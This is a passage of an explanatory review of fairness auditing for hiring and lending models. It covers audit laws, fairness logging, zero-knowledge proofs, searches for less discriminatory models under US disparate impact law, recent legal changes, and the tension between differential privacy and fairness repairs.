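Limited access to vendors' data is another obstacle to accountability. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research. The findings attracted news coverage, including Lichtenberg's (2026) *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment, and journalists cannot compel companies to answer. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their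 work may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union does for very large online platforms.

Laws that require audits do not always solve the problem. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers have considerable discretion over whether the law applies to them, which has limited its effect. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance appears to tell auditors to merge data from different positions and employers, the practice that hid the gaps at pymetrics. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) warns that an audit can satisfy this law without fully assessing bias, and that inadequate audits can make faulty systems seem more credible.

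### Whether developers keep the evidence

An auditor reviewing a decision a year later needs to know what the developer measured at the time. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, looked for such records in 85 GitHub projects. All the projects used software for at least one aim such as privacy, explainability or fairness, and 14 used it to assess or improve fairness.

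Foalem and colleagues collected 2,937 lines of code that write information to a log and examined a sample of 340. In the sample, 48 lines recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance measures such as accuracy, and 15 recorded the model's learned parameters. Most of the others recorded general debugging messages, and none recorded a fairness metric. The researchers conclude that developers calculate fairness metrics without logging them.

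The evidence for a general failure is weaker than it looks. The sample came from all 85 projects, most of which did not measure fairness, so it had few places where a fairness log could have appeared. One credit-risk project saved its fairness metrics in a separate file, which an auditor could still use. Public code is also weak evidence of what banks and employers keep internally.

Foalem and colleagues also surveyed contributors to the projects. Of the 22 who replied, 21 agreed that logging for fairness is vital to audits, but none said they recorded individual fairness metrics. One blamed management, writing that "the top-down commitment is missing". The response rate was 0.8%, so the survey can't show how common these views are, but it suggests that some developers who value such records don't keep them. Better software alone won't fix that if nobody asks for the records.

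### Proving a result without revealing the model

Companies often refuse outside audits because their models are trade secrets or their data are private. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could remove part of this objection by letting a company convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret information used in it.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, propose a system for such audits. The company publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, which would change if anyone altered the model. The company then translates the model's calculation into additions and multiplications and generates a proof that the fingerprinted model produced a given result from approved data. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the model's parameters.

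For a simple model that predicts income, generating a proof for one decision took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long as making the decision. Checking the proof took less than 0.2 seconds. Generating proofs is practical for an occasional audit but takes a lot of computation if done for every decision. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested only proofs that a model had calculated its outputs correctly, and left fairness audits to future work.

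Other researchers have built proofs of fairness itself. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) introduced one for neural networks in *FairProof*. *FairZK* (2025) describes a faster method that uses the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs. It took 343 seconds to prove the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters.

A proof about a fingerprinted model doesn't show that the company uses that model on real people. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars behave differently during tests. They recommend additional checks on the running system. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) offers a partial remedy by testing group fairness on the queries that users send, as well as on a prepared dataset.

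Cryptography also can't ensure that the company proves the right claim. Pymetrics could have given a valid proof that its pooled disparate impact ratio was above 0.8 while the gaps in individual positions stayed hidden. To protect applicants, a proof would have to cover each position separately, and someone other than the vendor would have to require this.

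## The search for equally accurate but less discriminatory models

Under the disparate impact doctrine in US discrimination law, a lender or employer can be liable for a policy that applies the same rules to everyone but disadvantages one group, even if nobody intended that result. This gives rejected applicants a way to demand more than a published metric. A case can depend on whether a fairer model would have worked as well, so the dispute over how much fairness reduces accuracy also matters in law.

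### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Disparate impact claims arise in employment, lending and housing. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, set out three steps. In the loan example, they would go as follows:

1. A rejected applicant shows a gap between groups, such as selection rates of 62% and 38%.
2. The lender replies that the model serves a legitimate business goal, because it predicts defaults reasonably well. Lawyers call this the business necessity defence.
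3. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same goal equally well with a smaller gap.

In employment cases, which fall under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the employer must also have refused to adopt the alternative.

For a lender that uses a model, the alternative may be another model trained on the same data. Training involves chance, since the software may start from random settings or learn from a random sample of past cases. Two runs can therefore produce models that are equally accurate but make different predictions for individuals and groups. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose the lender retrains its model and gets these results.

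| | Current model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| Loans approved | 500 | 500 |
| Approved applicants who would default | 70 | 70 |
| Selection rates, A and B | 62%, 38% | 58%, 42% |
| Statistical parity difference | 24 points | 16 points |

The lender would make as many good loans with either model, so accuracy can't justify the larger gap. The lender would need another reason to keep the current model, such as its being easier to explain.

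Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies have a duty to search for less discriminatory models. As *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) summarises the argument, if many equally accurate models exist, a company can't claim that accuracy makes its model's disparity between groups necessary, so it should search for a fairer model before using the one it has. The company is also better placed to search than the applicant, because it controls the data and the training.

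Critics object that nobody can say when a search for less discriminatory models is finished, since the next model might always be fairer. They also question how much a search would achieve, and a gap between groups that shrinks on test data may widen again once the model is in use.

### How much a search can find

A lender might argue that unequal base rates make a gap unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues worked out when this is true. They measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ reflects how much the lender minds wrong approvals. A set of decisions with equal selection rates and no loss of usefulness exists if the current model's usefulness is no higher than

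1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (difference in base rates).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay. All four are 500 in the loan example, so with λ = 1 the limit is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. The current model scores 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, which is below the limit, so the limit doesn't require it to have a gap.

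The proof counters a lender's claim that its model's disparities are mathematically necessary, but it doesn't show that the lender could build the fairer model, because it assumes full knowledge of who would repay. Wilms and Heitz's frontier is a tighter limit on what the lender could achieve because it assumes only the features that the lender has.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a fairer model exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. However, a company with full information could efficiently find a model very close to the best one. So if the law counts only alternatives that narrow the gap by more than a trivial amount, the difficulty is a poor excuse.

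Dai and colleagues found a fast, exact method for a special case in which decisions may depend on a person's group. Within a group, each decision reversed in the right direction narrows the gap by the same amount. As in Menon and Williamson's formula, the loss of accuracy is smallest for people closest to a 50% chance of repaying. The method reverses those decisions first and continues until the gap closes or the loss of accuracy reaches the permitted limit.

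On German Credit and on a dataset of 184,308 health records, the method eliminated the gap in selection rates while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On Adult, eliminating the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two percentage points.

A very large number of models can come close to the best accuracy. For N people, there are 2^N possible sets of yes-or-no decisions. Dai and colleagues show that roughly B^N of these are within a given tolerance of the best accuracy, where B rises from 1 towards 2 as the tolerance grows. For 1,000 people, that would be about 10^41 sets if B were 1.1 and about 10^79 if B were 1.2. A company that tolerates a slightly larger loss of accuracy has far more models to choose from, but nearly all of them lose almost as much accuracy as the company allows.

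Choosing models at random from this set misses much of the possible improvement in fairness. On German Credit, with a tolerance of two points of accuracy, taking the fairest of 40 random draws could cut the gap by 46%, whereas the deliberate search eliminated the gap while losing less than half a point.

These results are upper limits because ordinary training may not be able to produce those sets of decisions. The deliberate search also uses each person's group membership directly, and legal scholars disagree about how far the law allows that. Random retraining avoids this problem by using group membership only to compare finished models.

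Laufer and colleagues tested random retraining with ordinary models. For each method, they trained 10,000 versions and repeatedly drew 100 of them. From each draw, they chose the model with the smallest gap on one set of people and tested it on another. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100 on the Adult data.

| Model and source of variation | Change in gap | Change in usefulness | Chosen model was the fairest on new people |
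|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled data | −4.5 points | Not significant | 73% of the time |
| Logistic regression, resampled data | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

The gains on Adult are modest, but the random forests became both fairer and more useful. No change was significant on German Credit, which is much smaller and had little gap to begin with. The last column shows that an honest search will often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, which is a reason not to punish a company for having done so.

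Changing the model also changes who gets a loan. In the retraining example, at least 20 people in group A lose an approval and at least 20 in group B gain one. Dai and colleagues found that with a two-point tolerance, a random draw reversed 12% of predictions on German Credit, 7% on Adult and 5% on the health data. Closing the gap on German Credit reversed the decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, partly because women were the smaller group, so each reversal moved their average further. If an applicant's result depends on which of several equally accurate models the lender happened to choose, the applicant has some reason to call the decision arbitrary.

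### Whether a smaller gap lasts

Anyone who tries enough models will find one that by luck looks fair on the available data. Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Yasmine Hall warn in *D-hacking* (2024) that companies could exploit this if regulators accepted fairness results measured on training data. Developers normally guard against it by testing models on data they held back from training. Laufer and colleagues point out that in court, an applicant may already have used all the data to find the alternative model, leaving none for such a test.

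They illustrate the danger with an absurd rule that approves exactly the people in the lender's old data who repaid and, among people who have applied since, an equal share of each group. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and leaves no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but it is useless for deciding whether to approve the next applicant.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to ask whether the alternative model can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap between groups, rather than rely on measured figures alone. This is easiest to judge when both models are the same type. If an applicant offers a complex neural network in place of the lender's simple regression, its better figures may only mean that it has memorised the data.

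The choice of data can also affect whether a lender is found at fault. Suppose two models looked identical during development, and the lender arbitrarily picked the one that turned out to have the larger gap in use. The other model now looks like a less discriminatory alternative, although the lender could not have known this when choosing. Laufer and colleagues would judge past conduct on the data available during development. They accept that all the data together are a better guide to which model the lender should use next, and they leave courts to settle the tension between the two aims.

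### When a lender can stop searching

Federal guidance has never set how much a search should cost. In 2020 the housing department said companies need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, but in 2023 it said that some added cost would not rule out an alternative. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for deciding when to stop searching.

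The developer sets a cost, c, for training one more model and a value, b, for narrowing the gap by one point. Another model is worth training while the expected improvement exceeds c/b. The expected improvement is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does.

The developer knows neither quantity, so the rule uses an upper limit for each. If the smallest gap so far is u, the next model can't improve on it by more than u. After t models, where t is at least 2, the chance of a new best is at most

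1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

where δ is the accepted risk that this limit fails at any point in the search. The developer stops once u times this limit falls below c/b. The guarantee holds even though the developer looks at the results after every model before deciding whether to continue.

For a best gap of 16 points and δ of 5%, the limits are as follows.

| Models trained | Highest chance of a new best | Highest expected gain from one more |
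|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41% | 6.6 points |
| 101 | 7.3% | 1.2 points |
| 1,001 | 1.0% | 0.16 points |

A lender that considers gains below 0.2 points not worth the cost would stop after about 770 models, and could show a court the calculation. If it can assume that very fair models are at least as rare as slightly less fair ones, the limit on the improvement falls to u/2 and the search ends sooner.

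The rule requires a random training procedure that the developer fixes in advance, so earlier results can't guide later attempts. Every model must also be accurate enough to use. Because of luck, the model with the smallest measured gap usually has a true gap larger than the measured one. The rule assumes that this difference doesn't shrink, on average, as the search continues.

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on New York mortgage applications, a census employment dataset and the Adult dataset, using three common types of model. The gap often varied by about 20 points between retrained models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. The true gain from training another model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and within ten in several tests. Following the rule typically meant training tens of models more than necessary, and even more on the mortgage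 data and with logistic regression. The extra models cost almost nothing, since training about four million cost roughly $165.

These tests used samples of 3,000 people. Commercial lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, which makes training more expensive and probably leaves less variation between models to exploit.

The stopping rule is a good answer to the complaint that retraining could go on forever, but a lender could satisfy it by choosing a training procedure that produces little variety. Hays and colleagues present the rule as one part of a wider search, which might also cover different features or data. A lender could also set b, the value it places on a point of fairness, very low. An outsider can partly check this. If a model costs $10 to train and the lender stopped when the upper limit on the gain was 0.2 points, it valued a point of fairness at no more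 than $50.

### When the applicant has to find the alternative

Until the law requires lenders to search for fairer models, the applicant usually bears the burden at the third step, but rarely has the money to train a rival model or access to the lender's data. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving that a fairer model exists without building it. If the contested model is far from the Pareto frontier for models of its size, it should be possible to build a fairer one that performs equally well.

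Their method estimates that frontier from small models. They measure performance by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and fairness by the gap in average scores between groups. Their formula has the form

lowest loss at a given gap = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + f(gap),

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the number of training examples, and f is a curve with three further constants. A larger model or more data lowers the whole frontier without changing its shape.

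The applicant trains small models with different penalties for unfairness, plots the frontier they form and fits the formula's seven constants. The applicant then enters the contested model's N and D to estimate the frontier for models of its size. If the contested model has a gap of 24 points and the estimated frontier reaches the same loss with a gap of 15, a fairer model could narrow the gap by about nine points. The lender would have to disclose only N, D and a small sample of its training data, and the applicant would also need test data.

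In principle, seven small models are enough to fit seven constants, but Cen and colleagues used 100 penalty settings with three runs each, on synthetic data about 10,000 people. The fitted curves followed the measured frontiers closely as the models grew, even though the data broke one of the theory's assumptions. However, they did not vary the amount of data, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well.

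Cen and colleagues call the method conservative, because small models trained in practice rarely reach the true frontier and the formula gives an upper limit on the loss. This claim is weaker when an applicant extrapolates to a much larger model, since a poorly fitted curve could err in either direction. Without a test on real lending or hiring data, the method is better suited to persuading a judge to order more disclosure than to winning a case. Cen and colleagues also suggest using it to seek disclosure if courts won't accept the estimate as proof.

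### US law since Executive Order 14281

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability and to work towards eliminating it as far as possible. The order did not repeal any statute, so private plaintiffs and states can still sue where the law allows.

Federal enforcement against disparate impact has largely stopped. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact, leaving those workers to sue on their own. The Federal Trade Commission dropped such cases in August 2026, arguing that they exceed its authority and push companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in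 July, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.

The Justice Department went further in June 2026, with a legal opinion that liability should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and the plaintiff's alternative would have to be equally effective. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

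Whether private plaintiffs can sue over disparate impact depends on the field. Workers still can, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. In May 2025 a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval for job applicants aged 40 and over to pursue a joint claim under a separate age discrimination law against the software company Workday. In housing, the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims in 2015, which also helps people refused a mortgage.

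Other borrowers are in a weaker position. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact, and lawyers bringing disparate impact claims have relied partly on Regulation B, which implements the Act. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to declare that the Act does not allow such claims, and it has since removed or narrowed three protections in the regulation. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes in October 2026, according to a statement by their lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

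Some states still enforce the disparate impact doctrine. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which it accused of failing to test its AI lending models for disparate impact. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that December. Executive Order 14281 also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides such state rules, so lenders can't assume that either the state duties or the federal retreat will last.

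The Supreme Court may soon affect private claims too. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Court agreed to hear a case on admissions to selective middle schools in Maryland. The question is whether people who say a race-neutral policy targeted their group must show that it harmed the group disproportionately. The case concerns intentional discrimination, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could change how disparate impact works in employment.

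## Whether private training and fairness repairs work against each other

A lender searching for a fairer model trains on the same borrowers' records many times, and a trained model can reveal information about those borrowers. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal. Some researchers have found that private training widens gaps between groups, and others that fairness repairs make models reveal more about the people in their training data. But researchers have also built models that are both private and fair. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies differ in how many records each group has and how strictly they define privacy and fairness.

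### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose the lender trains a model twice, once with a particular borrower's record and once without it. Under differential privacy, both runs must have almost the same chance of producing any given model, so someone who sees the model learns little about whether that record was in the data. Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

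Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible models.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, including one person's record can multiply the probability of a result by at most 1.1. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is about 3,000. The second parameter, δ, allows a small exception to this limit, often one in a million or less. Researchers call the guarantee "pure" when δ is zero and "approximate" otherwise.

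The guarantee doesn't hide general patterns. If 99% of people in a postcode smoke, anyone can guess that a particular resident smokes, whether or not that resident's record was in the data. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) recounts a proof that no useful release of data can prevent all such inferences.

### How private training works

A neural network learns from gradients. For each training example, the software calculates which adjustment to the model's parameters would reduce its error on that example. Private gradient training works as follows:

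1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each one.
3. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so that no single person can move the model far. This is known as clipping.
4. Add the gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the model.
6. Repeat, keeping a running total of the privacy used up, which gives the final ε.

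Clipping and noise can both hurt small groups most. A model that has seen few examples from a group makes larger errors on that group, so the group's gradients are larger and clipping removes more of each one. The noise is the same size regardless of who is in the batch, but a small group has fewer gradients to outweigh it.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, separated the two effects using images of handwritten digits. They kept 500 images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit, so a batch of 256 contained two or three 8s. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for 8s had a length of 12, while those for the other digits were below 3. Clipping each image's gradient to a maximum length of 1 limited the combined gradient of three 8s to a length of 3, while that of the 28 or so images of another digit could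 reach 28.

Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the digit 8 from 97% to 93%. Together, at ε = 6.23, they lowered it to 77%, while accuracy on the digit 2 fell only from 99% to 98%. Larger batches narrowed the gap but weakened privacy, and longer training didn't help.

Private models also lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of 30,000 training images, and on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000. Group size was not the only factor. In a set of nature photographs, the private model recognised reptiles well even though they were fairly rare.

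### How to measure leakage

Membership inference offers a way to measure leakage from any model, private or not. An auditor takes some people whose records were in the training data and some whose records were not, then checks how well the model's behaviour distinguishes them. Models usually make smaller errors on records they were trained on. The risk score is

(share of training records identified + share of other records identified) / 2.

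A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the auditor identified everyone correctly. The auditor can calculate the score for each subgroup and subtract the lowest from the highest. If the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.70, the difference would be 0.18, a gap that an average over everyone might not show.

Differential privacy sets an upper bound on the score an attack can reach. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2020) gives this bound as (e^ε + δ)/2, which rules nothing out when ε is above about 0.7 because it then exceeds 1. Applying the definition in both directions gives a tighter bound of (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.73 at ε = 1 but 0.9997 at ε = 8. If an auditor measures a score near 0.5 on a model with ε = 8, the attacks tried so far have failed, but the guarantee does not rule out much better ones.

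### When a fairness repair makes a model memorise people

Chang and Shokri tested whether fairness repairs increase leakage. They divided people into four subgroups by sensitive attribute and true outcome, and used a repair that imposes equalised odds during training. In their synthetic data, the smallest subgroup contained about 50 of 2,500 people, and they used half of the data for training. The table shows the results for that subgroup.

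| | No repair | Repair during training | Decisions adjusted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training data | 52% | 80% | 48% |
| Accuracy on new people | 39% | 49% | 41% |
| Risk score | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Applying the fairness repair during training raised the subgroup's accuracy by 28 points on the training data but by only 10 points on new people. The model had about 25 examples to learn from and mostly memorised them, which made them easier to identify. Hardt and colleagues' method, which adjusts decisions after training, reduced privacy leakage. However, it equalised the odds mainly by lowering accuracy from 85% to 48% for people in the larger group who had the same true outcome as the subgroup.

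The result was worse on a dataset of law students. In a subgroup with 2.7% of the records, the repair made students much easier to identify, raising a decision tree's risk score from 0.71 to 0.82, while accuracy on new people rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%. With a simpler tree, the risk score rose only from 0.56 to 0.58.

When Chang and Shokri grouped the COMPAS data by sex, however, the leakage score fell slightly for one subgroup and stayed the same for another. The privacy risk seems greatest when a flexible model has to meet a fairness target on training data that contain too few people from one subgroup.

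### What the impossibility theorems assume

Some theorems appear to rule out models that are both private and fair. Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* shows that if a training procedure satisfies pure differential privacy, with any finite ε, and always produces an approximately fair model, whatever the population, then it can only produce models that approve everyone or refuse everyone.

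The proof relies on the fact that, under pure differential privacy, changing one record can alter the probability of producing a given model only by a limited factor, so it cannot reduce a nonzero probability to zero. A model that is possible with one dataset must therefore remain possible after one record changes. Since changing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, every model the procedure could ever produce is possible for every population. Each of those models must therefore be fair for every population. But any model that approves some applicants and refuses others would be unfair in a population where nearly all those it refuses are good borrowers from one group and nearly all those it approves are bad borrowers from the other.

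These conditions are much stricter than a lender needs, since a lender serves one population and could accept a small chance of an unfair model. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues had published a weaker version of the theorem in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (2019), but Agarwal found a gap in its proof. The paper also shows that a private procedure can, with high probability, produce a model that is approximately fair and useful. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) shows that, even without privacy, requiring exact equal opportunity rules out useful accuracy for some populations.

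Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, proved that a private model can be accurate overall but much less accurate on small subpopulations. Their result covers approximate differential privacy, the kind most developers use. They consider data with a few large subpopulations and a huge number of tiny ones, many of which appear at most once in the training data. In their setting, learning about one subpopulation doesn't help with another. They assume that ε is below 1.11, δ is below 0.01 and the model makes no mistakes on any subpopulation that appears more than once. For some populations, overall error is then below 2.5%, but error on the tiny subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. They also show that a developer can restore fairness under strict privacy by accepting lower overall accuracy.

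A tiny subpopulation in this theorem is closer to a rare combination of characteristics than to a racial group with thousands of records. The theorem therefore gives reason for concern about people with unusual circumstances, whom a comparison of two large groups would miss.

Watson reviews this research and proposes a rule for how much data a developer needs. The number of records grows in proportion to

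d / (ε² × m × F²),

where d is the number of features, m is the smaller group's share of the data and F is the largest gap allowed. Halving ε or F would quadruple the data needed. Solving Watson's fairness condition gives the same expression without d, so the rule probably overstates the requirement for models with many features. Watson also describes a model like COMPAS whose gap in false positive rates grows from three points to ten under private training, but those figures are illustrative, not measured.

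### When private training and fairness coexist

Private training moves a model's parameters slightly. A small move can reverse a person's decision only if that person was near the cut-off, so it can't change a group's rates by much. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, turned this idea into a limit. With high probability, private training changes a group's fairness score, which compares its rate with everyone's, by at most an amount proportional to

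χ√d / (nε),

where n is the number of training records and d is the number of parameters. The factor χ is larger when the model is less confident about more people.

The limit applies to models such as regularised logistic regression, whose loss is strongly convex and Lipschitz. This means the training error has a single lowest point, rises steadily around it and never changes too sharply. Neural networks don't meet these conditions.

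At ε = 1, private training could change the equal opportunity score by at most 10.4 points with 182,339 celebrity photographs, and by at most 0.17 points with 1.5 million census records. The limit became useful at about 100,000 records. The private models that Mangold and colleagues trained stayed well within the limit.

These results don't contradict Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's, because the digit experiment used a neural network and only 500 images of the digit 8. The limit also applies only to the change that private training causes, so a model that starts with a 24-point gap could keep nearly all of it.

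Watson's own review includes some evidence that privacy and fairness can coexist. It reproduces results from Pannekoek and Spigler, who trained four neural networks on the Adult data. The private networks had ε = 0.1, which is strong protection.

| Neural network | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1% | 13.1 points |
| Fair | 79.3% | 5.7 points |
| Private | 84.0% | 13.6 points |
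| Private and fair | 83.0% | 4.8 points |

Watson writes that combining privacy and fairness reduced accuracy most, but in these figures the loss is only about one point. The private and fair network was also more accurate than the one trained for fairness alone, although that network's accuracy varied a lot between runs. The private and fair logistic regression did worse, with an accuracy of 74.9%, although its gap was only 0.3 points. About three-quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everyone would be about as accurate and have no gap.

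Other methods are designed for both privacy and fairness from the start. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* presents two algorithms for equalised odds, one of which needs to know each applicant's group when it makes a decision. The algorithms don't contradict Agarwal's theorem because they use approximate differential privacy, as *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) explains. Chang and Shokri add that the algorithms protect people's sensitive attributes but don't hide whether their records were in the training data. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) describes a case in which selecting people partly at random can be both private and perfectly fair, but the randomness also affects accuracy.

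A simpler option is to train the model privately and then set a separate cut-off for each group. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee as long as the lender doesn't reuse the training records to set the cut-offs. If the lender uses other borrowers' records instead, the guarantee doesn't cover those borrowers.

Watson also mentions giving a minority group a larger ε, such as 2 instead of 0.5, so that noise reduces accuracy less for that group. This would weaken privacy protection for people who are often already the easiest to identify.

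### An audit of five fairness repairs

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, July 2026) reported a much broader test. The researchers used a synthetic dataset and ten versions of six real ones, which covered bank marketing, COMPAS, German Credit, a medical survey, law school admissions and law school grades. The real datasets had between 1,000 and 30,448 records. They trained decision trees, neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. They also trained private forests, mainly with ε of 1, 10 and 50, and private neural networks with ε = 8. They measured leakage with three kinds of membership inference and averaged the results over 20 runs.

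| Repair | What it changes | Effect on leakage without private training |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | Balances favourable outcomes between groups in the training data | Small reductions on some datasets, increases in some neural networks |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters features so that they reveal less about a person's group | Inconsistent |
| Reweighing | Gives some training records more weight | Small reductions |
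| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Adds a fairness requirement during training | Largest reductions in forests, poor results in trees and neural networks |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Alters the finished model's probabilities | Scores near 0.5, but large losses of accuracy for some subgroups |

Chang and Shokri used the exponentiated gradient method on trees and neural networks, and it also did badly on both in the new audit. The two studies therefore agree on these models, but the results for forests show that the earlier finding doesn't extend to every type of model.

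Smaller subgroups leaked more under every repair. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which a record's influence on the model is inversely proportional to the size of its subgroup, so a record in a subgroup of 50 has 100 times the influence of one in a subgroup of 5,000. The approximation assumes that the model learns about each subgroup mostly from that subgroup's own records.

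The repairs reportedly kept overall accuracy within 1 to 3% of the original but changed accuracy in individual subgroups by up to 33%. In the bank data, reweighing lowered a decision tree's accuracy from 50% to 34% for people under 25 with the favourable label. That subgroup makes up only 0.7% of the records in Chang and Shokri's version of these data, so the loss would lower overall accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

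Calibrated equalised odds caused shifts much larger than 33%. On the synthetic data, it left a decision tree with 95% accuracy for people with the favourable label and 5% for everyone else, in both groups. A model that approved about 95% of people, whatever their label, would get those results. Its selection rates and error rates would be nearly equal across groups and its leakage would be near 0.5, but its overall accuracy would fall from about 87% to 57%.

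### Whether the private models refused nearly everyone

Private training brought leakage close to 0.5 in most subgroups, regardless of which repair was used with it. It also changed who received correct decisions. The table shows how accuracy changed in one set of tests when the researchers replaced an ordinary forest with a private one and applied no repair.

| Group and true label | Bank | Medical survey | Synthetic |
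|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged, unfavourable | +14.0 points | +3.3 points | −23.8 points |
| Privileged, unfavourable | +3.4 points | +6.5 points | +6.1 points |
| Unprivileged, favourable | −55.5 points | −31.7 points | +3.9 points |
| Privileged, favourable | −42.6 points | −38.5 points | −4.0 points |

Suleymanov and colleagues describe both favourable-label subgroups as privileged, but by their own definitions one of them belongs to the unprivileged group. Members of both subgroups deserved a favourable decision, so accuracy in these subgroups is the true positive rate. Accuracy in the other two is 100% minus the false positive rate.

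In the bank and medical data, the true positive rate fell below 5% in both groups while accuracy rose for people with the unfavourable label. This is what would happen if the private forest predicted the unfavourable label for nearly everyone (in the bank data, that a customer will turn down an offer). This would be hard to detect from overall accuracy. In Chang and Shokri's version of the bank data, 87.4% of records have the unfavourable label, so a model that predicted it for everyone would be 87.4% accurate. Weighted by those shares, the changes in the table lower overall accuracy by only 2.3 points.

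The bank figures imply that private training would improve the fairness score, reducing the equal opportunity difference from between 8 and 18 points to less than 5, because both groups' true positive rates fell almost to zero. Suleymanov and colleagues also warn that better fairness scores under private training often reflected worse service for every group.

Private models often drift towards whichever label is more common. This describes the results better than saying the models refuse nearly everyone, which explains only some of them. In another set of tests on the bank data, true positive rates fell by 35 to 40 points but stayed above 5%. When the researchers combined a private forest with exponentiated gradient reduction in those tests, accuracy fell in all four subgroups. In the synthetic data, where 90% of the unprivileged group has the favourable label, the private forest did much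 worse on the other 10%. A private neural network trained on reweighed synthetic data approved nearly everyone.

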